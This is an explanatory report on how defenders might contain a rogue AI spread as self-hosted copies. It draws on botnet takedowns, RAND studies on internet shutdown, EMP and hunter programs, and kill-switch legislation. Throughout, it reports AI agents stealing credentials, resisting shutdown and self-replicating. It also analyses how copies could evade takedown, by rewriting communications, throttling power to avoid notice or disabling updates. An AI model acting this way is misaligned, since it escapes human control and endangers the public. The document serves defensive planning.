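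By early November 2026, Google and its partners had disrupted **X.CPE**, a botnet of television boxes that were sold with the malware already installed. The boxes were in more than 200 countries and territories, according to IT-Online's *Set-top box botnet hit more than 41 000 SA homes* (2026). TechRadar's *Google leads takedown of massive XCPE malware botnet* reports that Google accused the manufacturer, Videostrong, of installing the malware deliberately. Google took down command domains and servers, and banned the company from making certified Android devices. It expects the loss of the domains to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other infected devices. Taking down the domains doesn't remove the malware from the boxes, and the manufacturer, which would normally supply a clean update, is the company accused of installing it.

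Some takedowns have to be repeated. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports that police took 102 servers used by StealC, a password-stealing program, in November, after an earlier action in June. The same operation cleaned 681 websites that were spreading another program, Gootloader. Having a website's administrator remove the malware is easier than finding the owners of thousands of home computers.

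### How quickly people clean their machines

After a takedown, bots usually stay on the machines until someone removes them. The speed of this clean-up is the best available evidence for d, the removal rate in the growth condition. The table shows rates calculated from the results of several clean-ups, assuming each rate stayed constant.

| Clean-up | Result | Removals per machine per day (d) |
|---|---|---|
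| Conficker, after defenders had blocked its orders | From perhaps 6 million machines to about 1 million in six years | 0.0008 |
| GameOver Zeus, with wide publicity and help from internet providers | 31% fewer infected machines in about six weeks | 0.009 |
| Mirai, without any notice to customers | 58–74% clean in 14 days | 0.06–0.10 |
| Mirai, with customers cut off until they acted | 92% clean in 14 days | 0.18 |

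The Conficker rate depends on an uncertain estimate of its peak, but a peak of 9 million would raise the rate only to 0.001. In 2015, Hadi Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology studied the clean-up and found that national campaigns against botnets had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator wasn't worth contacting customers about. They would probably try harder against an AI that was still doing damage.

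The Mirai results come from a 2019 study by Orçun Çetin and colleagues of 220 customers with infected devices. Emails had no measurable effect, but quarantine did. In quarantine, the provider restricted a customer's internet access and showed instructions for cleaning the device. The cleanup rates are unusually high because Mirai exists only in a device's temporary memory, so restarting the device removes it. An AI whose weights were stored on a disk could start again after a reboot.

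If 100,000 machines were infected and there were no new infections, getting down to one would take about 39 years at the Conficker rate, about three and a half years at the GameOver Zeus rate, and about nine weeks with quarantine. A removal command could be much faster, but only on machines that are switched on and accept it.

### How a population of AI copies differs

The table applies the methods used against botnets to an AI running as many self-hosted copies.

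| Method | Effect on a botnet | Probable effect on self-hosted AI copies |
|---|---|---|
| Seize servers or domains | Bots stop receiving orders | Copies lose any service they shared but keep running |
| Sinkhole their traffic | Reveals infected machines | Works only if copies contact an address that defenders can take over |
| Poison peer lists | Isolates the bots from their operator | Disrupts coordination but leaves each copy able to act |
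| Send a removal command | Deletes the bots it reaches | Fails if copies check or ignore commands |
| Fix a security hole | Stops new infections through that hole | Copies may find another hole |
| Notify owners | Slow for home devices | Probably faster for expensive servers |
| Arrest the operator | May stop updates and new attacks | May leave nobody able to recall the copies |

Cutting off a bot's orders works because the bot can't decide what to do next. Isolating a self-hosted AI copy might have little effect on what it does, because it can make its own decisions. Isolation would have more effect on an agent like BobClaw, which relies on a hosted model much as a bot relies on its command server. In the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, most infected machines depended on models running elsewhere, so the machines with accelerators resembled Sality's super peers.

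An AI could also respond to a takedown without waiting for a human operator. CrowdStrike could exploit the same weakness in Sality on thousands of machines because the program couldn't change. Copies of an AI could rewrite their communication software after losing contact, and might each do so differently. But those changes could break the software or stop the copies from recognising one another.

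Backups would make a complete shutdown harder. If a rogue AI used an open-weight model, a surviving copy would only need to hide its instructions and memory, since defenders can't remove the public weights from every computer. But shutting down every running copy would still stop the AI, unless a timer or a person started a backup.

A large model's need for hardware gives defenders their greatest advantage over it. A thousand copies of Mistral Large 4 would need about a thousand servers, each drawing about ten kilowatts, and many of the owners would notice a server that was busy without a customer. Defenders might have to contact a few hundred companies, compared with the owners of half a million or more computers in the GameOver Zeus case. Sales records could help them find some of the servers, and downloading a copy's 525 GB of weights would cause a noticeable spike in network traffic.

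Copies that coordinate must also communicate. OpenAI's agents used a shared message board in July, and its messages later helped investigators work out what the agents had done. Defenders who found such a channel early could read it or, as with Sality, join it and send false information. The copies could require digital signatures on messages, but investigators who captured one machine might obtain its signing key. If every copy had its own key, the others could reject messages from the captured one, provided they noticed the capture.

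Copies of the AI could avoid these risks by never communicating. They would then waste effort attacking machines that other copies had already tried, and they couldn't warn each other about defenders. But an AI that only had to keep spreading might not need its copies to coordinate. Conficker spread from computer to computer without waiting for orders, and it remained on hundreds of thousands of machines after its operators had gone.

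### When a copy fits on one GPU

The hardware advantage shrinks when a capable model fits on a single GPU. A copy could then run on a home gaming computer, where there is no administrator and nobody tracks every hour of use. Downloading 15 GB of weights would not stand out to an internet provider, since many video games are larger.

Electricity use would still reveal some copies. A powerful gaming card can draw about 450 watts, or nearly 11 kilowatt-hours a day, which is more than a third of what an average American home uses. The owner might notice the heat, the fan noise or a higher electricity bill. But a copy could run at reduced power or stop whenever someone used the computer, as some cryptocurrency-mining malware already does. It would then get less work done and spread more slowly.

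If owners removed AI copies as slowly as they removed Conficker, the population could grow even if each copy made only one new copy every three years. At the GameOver Zeus removal rate, it could grow if each copy made one every three and a half months. Copying was much faster in the earlier example based on Anthropic's study, where each copy made about 0.14 new copies per day. Of the clean-ups in the table, only quarantine removed machines at a higher rate than that. At that copying rate, removing 0.18 of the copies per day would halve the population about every 17 days.

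To achieve that rate, internet providers around the world would have to act together and know which customers to quarantine. Mirai devices are easy to identify because they constantly scan the internet for new targets. An AI copy that did the same would also be easy to identify, but defenders might miss many copies that attacked only a few carefully chosen machines.

Companies that update software on millions of computers could help find computers that an AI had hijacked. Microsoft, for example, could search Windows computers for model files and ask the owners whether they had installed them. Many people who had never used a local AI model would recognise that something was wrong. But this would work only on computers that still accepted Microsoft's updates. Conficker switched off automatic updates on the machines it infected, and an AI with administrator access could do the same.

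## What last resorts exist against an AI that has spread worldwide?

Quarantine and software updates work only where someone can tell which machines are infected. A government that couldn't identify them and was failing to contain the AI might consider measures that affect every machine in an area at once. Some of these would affect a single building, but the most extreme would cut off communications or electricity for billions of people.

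### Disconnecting a building or a region

A data-centre company that suspects one of its servers is running a copy of the AI can unplug the server's network cable or cut its power. Unplugging the cable keeps the copy from attacking anything outside and lets investigators examine the server's memory, but the copy keeps running and could delete evidence. Cutting the power stops the copy at once and erases the memory, though the weights and instructions stay on the disk.

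A large data centre can keep running after its grid power is cut, because it has batteries and diesel generators, often with fuel for a day or two. Someone also has to go there and stop the generators. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that draw 75 megawatts or more to have equipment for disconnecting them when the grid runs short of power. The same equipment could help in an AI emergency, but a single server in an office draws far too little power for the law to cover it.

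A regional blackout would reach small sites too. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity for much of a day. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, reported that internet traffic fell by 80 to 90 per cent. Large data centres kept running on their generators. So a deliberate blackout would switch off gaming computers that host small models, but the machines best suited to a large model would stay on. It would also endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home, and several people died in the 2025 blackout.

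When the power came back, copies stored on disk could start again, so defenders would still have to find and clean the infected machines.

### Finding copies and limiting the damage

Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of emergency measure in an appendix to their paper on halting dangerous AI. One is to find the hardware the AI runs on, for example by tracing its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The internet provider's records may show which customer was using that address. If the AI relays its traffic through other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July, tracing the address leads to those people first. Barnett and colleagues also suggest looking for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. Watermarks would be less useful with an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can usually leave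 them out. The paper accepts that finding a rogue AI could be "effectively impossible".

Proposed ways to slow the AI's spread include identity checks, a wide search for security holes before the AI finds them, and publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate. The campaigns could make it harder for the AI to recruit people to open accounts or receive deliveries. They would do less to deter people who already suspected they were working for an AI and wanted the money.

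In the appendix, Barnett and colleagues call shutting down an AI confined to data centres fairly straightforward, but they don't know whether any method would work if the AI had spread to personal computers. They propose research on switching off parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and "pervasive cyber weapons".

Their last suggestion, circuit breakers for infrastructure, would limit the harm without stopping the AI. American stock exchanges already pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, whatever the cause. Barnett and colleagues want similar safeguards for power grids and supply chains. These would work even if nobody had realised that an AI was responsible, and would also be useful for ordinary failures.

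### Could a government switch off the internet?

Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* suggests that killing a rogue AI might require taking down the internet, or large parts of it. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined how a government might try. He imagined an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and that threatened the survival of the US government or of humanity. He considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He therefore left out cutting power to data centres and military strikes on them, which he thought would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

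The internet has no central off switch. It consists of many thousands of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce routes to the addresses they can reach. If a network withdraws the routes to its own addresses, other networks can no longer reach it. Facebook did this by accident in October 2021 and was unreachable for about six hours. The repair took longer because the staff's tools relied on the same network.

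Vermeer thinks that nearly the whole internet would become unreachable if all the backbone providers withdrew their routes at about the same time. Backbone providers are the large companies whose networks connect other networks across continents. Most of them are probably based outside the United States, and there is no published list of them. Withdrawals by only one or two providers would not be enough. When the American provider CenturyLink failed for several hours in August 2020, worldwide traffic fell by only about 3.5 per cent, by Cloudflare's estimate. Monitoring systems might also detect a mass withdrawal and automatically reverse it.

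The domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numeric addresses, would be an easier target for the United States. Its top level consists of 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of these organisations have headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Each "server" is really a group of machines, and the 13 groups contain nearly 2,000 machines. If all of them stopped, other computers would use stored answers for a while, but Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day.

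People would notice the loss of domain name lookups much more than an AI would. A program can connect to a numeric address without looking up a name. At four bytes each, the addresses of 100,000 other copies would take up only 400 kilobytes. An agent could also save the address of its model provider.

Cutting the internet's physical links would be more reliable where it worked, but there are too many to cut them all. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic. However, large companies such as cloud providers have private links that bypass the exchange points.

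| Target | What a government would have to control | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Nearly all the backbone providers, most of them probably foreign | Traffic within each network and over links between smaller networks |
| Names | 12 organisations that run 13 root servers | Connections to numeric addresses |
| Physical links | Over 1,500 exchange points and 600 cables | Private links, satellites and connections within a country |

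Vermeer concludes that interfering with internet routing or domain names might be feasible, at least for a time, but that a capable AI could probably find a way around either. He considers a complete physical shutdown of the internet impossible on any useful timescale.

### Why copies would keep running

Even a complete internet shutdown would leave a self-hosted copy of the AI running, because its weights and processor are in the same machine. The copy couldn't attack distant computers or coordinate with other copies, but it could keep controlling local systems, such as a factory's machines or an office network. Agents like BobClaw and copies split between several homes would stop working, because they need the internet to run.

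A shutdown would lower the copying rate b in the growth condition, but it would probably lower the removal rate d as well, because it would hinder the people trying to remove the copies. In the earlier illustration, b is 0.10 and d is 0.05 per day, so 100 copies become about 450 in 30 days. If a shutdown cut both rates by 90 per cent, there would be about 116 copies after 30 days. If b fell by 90 per cent while technicians in vans kept d at 0.05, there would be about 30.

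A shutdown is therefore worth considering only if the clean-up can continue without the internet. Technicians would need printed lists of sites, removal tools on USB sticks and some way to report back. Telephones might not work, since most calls now travel over the same cables and equipment as internet traffic. The shutdown would also interrupt payments, hospital systems and food deliveries, so a government would face pressure to end it within days. Any copy the technicians had missed could then resume spreading at its old rate.

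### What got through in Afghanistan and Iran

Governments have shut down the internet in single countries, but some communication can still get through. The Taliban cut off Afghanistan's internet for about 48 hours from 29 September 2025. Mobile phones also failed, banks closed and airlines cancelled flights. United Nations staff had to rely on radio and a few satellite links.

Iran's government imposed a longer shutdown on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, measured connectivity at about 1 per cent of normal. Some Iranians still got online through smuggled terminals for the satellite service Starlink, which the government tried to jam. The government also kept connections open for some users it trusted.

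Cutting internet connectivity to 1 per cent would severely restrict a population but might leave enough for an AI. Even a slow connection could carry BobClaw's text files in under a second, and a good satellite link could carry the weights of a small model. An AI on the servers of a bank or ministry with approved access would not need a satellite link.

Both governments also controlled the small number of gateways that carried their country's international traffic. Nobody has that control worldwide, so a worldwide shutdown would require nearly 200 governments to act together, including some that might doubt the threat or suspect a trick. If even one country stayed connected, the AI could continue there.

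### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that creates sudden voltages in wires on the ground. According to Vermeer, the pulse can reach about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. That could destroy small components connected to the wire. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable.

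The best-known test of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse took place in 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse knocked out about 300 street lights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. This is weak evidence of how a pulse would affect today's computers. Their chips run at lower voltages and are easier to damage, but many have protection against static electricity, which also helps against a pulse.

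Buildings provide some protection too. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field about tenfold, which would lower the 500 volts to 50. Data centres often have thick walls and few windows, so the AI's best machines might be among the better protected. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

The number of weapons is another difficulty. To produce the strongest fields on the ground, a weapon has to explode less than 100 kilometres up. The pulse then covers more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half of the maximum strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland, receive more than three-quarters of it. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

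15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions

Covering the whole target area with electromagnetic pulses would take 1,500 nuclear explosions. The American stockpile has about 3,700 warheads, but the military would also need suitable designs and enough missiles to carry them. It also couldn't set them all off together, because each explosion disturbs the upper atmosphere, which needs an unknown amount of time to recover before the next one can produce a full pulse. The first explosions would therefore warn an AI that had machines elsewhere.

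To make sense, the attack would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people, which seems unlikely in most cases. A slower part of the pulse drives currents through long power lines and could wreck the grid, and large transformers can take years to replace. People would lose electricity, water pumps and communications while still fighting the AI, which might have backups on disconnected disks. An AI that needs human-run power stations would be harmed too, but Vermeer's scenario assumes one that can survive without human maintainers.

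Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating. The launch would look to Russia or China like the start of a nuclear war. The United States could warn them and explain its purpose, but they would have to believe the explanation within minutes, while an AI might be faking messages. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. If defenders knew where the important machines were, they could cut the power to those sites instead.

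### Programs that fight the AI

Defenders could also release a program that spreads from computer to computer as the AI does. Vermeer considers two speculative versions. One is "digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist. The vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the processing power on pointless calculations, so that a rogue AI on the same machines would run slowly or not at all. They would need to be good at breaking into computers and able to change themselves when the AI found a way to delete them.

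The vermin would affect the growth condition by reducing the number of machines available to the AI. Patching the security holes on those machines would have the same effect, and their owners could still use them. Vermin would make sense mainly when there was no time to develop a patch, or when the AI had found too many holes to patch.

A "hunter/killer" AI would find and remove copies of the rogue AI, which would directly raise d. It would need enough skill to beat an opponent that adapts, but people would also have to keep control of it, and these requirements conflict. If a human had to approve each deletion, the hunter would be easy to restrain but might be slower than an AI that copies itself in under an hour. If the hunter could choose its own targets, rewrite its own code and break into any machine, it would have most of the abilities that made the rogue AI dangerous, and a fault in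 its goals could make it a second rogue AI.

Vermeer considers a built-in kill switch desirable for digital vermin but possibly optional, because the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it against them.

The defenders would have a large advantage in computing power. A rogue AI has to gather machines one by one, while a government could give its hunter whole data centres. The defenders could use that power to find security holes faster or run a much more capable model. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. But computing power wouldn't help the hunter enter a machine if the AI had already closed the holes it used to get in, as some malware does to keep out competitors.

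A simple version of the hunter appeared in 2003. That August, the Blaster worm infected Windows computers around the world through a flaw for which Microsoft had already published a patch. A week later, someone released Welchia, a worm that broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch and restarted the computer. Welchia was also programmed to delete itself in 2004.

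The Welchia worm may have been meant to help, but it caused serious disruption. To find new targets, each copy sent out so many test messages that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in system and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it interrupted the system that the State Department used to check visa applicants. It caused this disruption even though it had a narrow purpose, an expiry date and no ability to change itself. A modern worm built to hunt an AI could search more slowly to avoid flooding networks, but the AI would then have more time to copy itself.

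The police removal programs used against botnets were safer because they went only to machines that were already reporting to a server the police controlled. A program that hunts for copies of the AI under the same limit couldn't reach copies that don't report to any server. It would also be breaking into computers in other countries, whose owners or governments might mistake it for an attack.

Vermeer suggests releasing hunter programs first, then shutting down the internet, and using a nuclear pulse only if all else fails. It makes sense to release the hunter programs before the shutdown because they need the internet to spread, but this also gives the AI time to prepare for the shutdown. He thinks hunter programs are more likely to work than the other options, but that all of them are unlikely to be reliable. He therefore puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning with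 other countries beforehand, since coordinated local measures could replace some of the drastic ones.

### What officials asked for in a rehearsal

In 2025, RAND ran an exercise to see what American leaders might do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four two-hour runs of the same scenario, with 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the heads of departments on the National Security Council and had to advise the president.

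In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, participants learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories, and they didn't communicate or reveal their aims.

Participants could hardly agree on a response before they knew the cause of the attack. They thought it would be an act of war if China was responsible, and some of their preferred responses involved moving quickly to deter China around Taiwan. But if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to secure networks. Doing both at once would be very difficult. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that uncertainty about the cause could last for days.

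Participants recommended some steps that would be useful whoever was to blame: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Once they knew the attacker was an AI, they also wanted to strike back, and suggested measures ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

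The participants lacked the means to do most of this. No one could tell them which connected machines were most at risk, how to switch off only those, or what the economic damage would be. Many of the machines came from foreign companies. Participants also wanted experts who could quickly analyse a captured copy of the AI, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. In one run, they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks they would need to carry out their plans.

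They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps even by destroying connected devices that could be dangerous. Others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Smith and colleagues designed a severe scenario and told participants in its second half that an AI was responsible, so the exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is. It is better evidence of how unprepared the participants felt, although most of them were analysts, not the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis.

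### Who could give the order?

An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval, but the authority to shut down the internet is much less clear. A law from the 1930s lets the president take over or close communication facilities during a war or the threat of one, but Congress wrote it with telegraphs and telephones in mind, and no president has tested it on the internet. It also gives the president no power over companies abroad.

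As of late November 2026, the US had no federal law written specifically to let the government order the shutdown of a rogue AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create that power. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require major developers to keep the ability to slow, restrict or shut down their own systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. The department could issue an order if, for example, an AI sabotaged an instruction to shut down, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. It could not shut down a system itself, and it would have to start with milder measures if those were enough.

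The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would also exclude incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

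Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government would be very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against intrusions of this kind. He also worries that companies would do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable because companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident, while the agents in July stole and used credentials within hours. The power could still matter if a company knew about a problem and refused to act, or wanted to keep a profitable system running.

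An order to a developer would not affect self-hosted copies. For example, since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but a recall doesn't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

Countries would also need a way to tell one another about an AI incident. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for this, much like the one participants in the RAND exercise had asked for the year before. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe the channel in nearly the same words, though the White House calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence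 Incidents* (2026).

The usefulness of a US-China hotline for AI incidents will depend on details that were still undecided shortly before President Trump and President Xi were due to discuss it on 18 and 19 November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. The article also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who writes that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. That government would first have to know that the agents came from its own country, and in July even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents.
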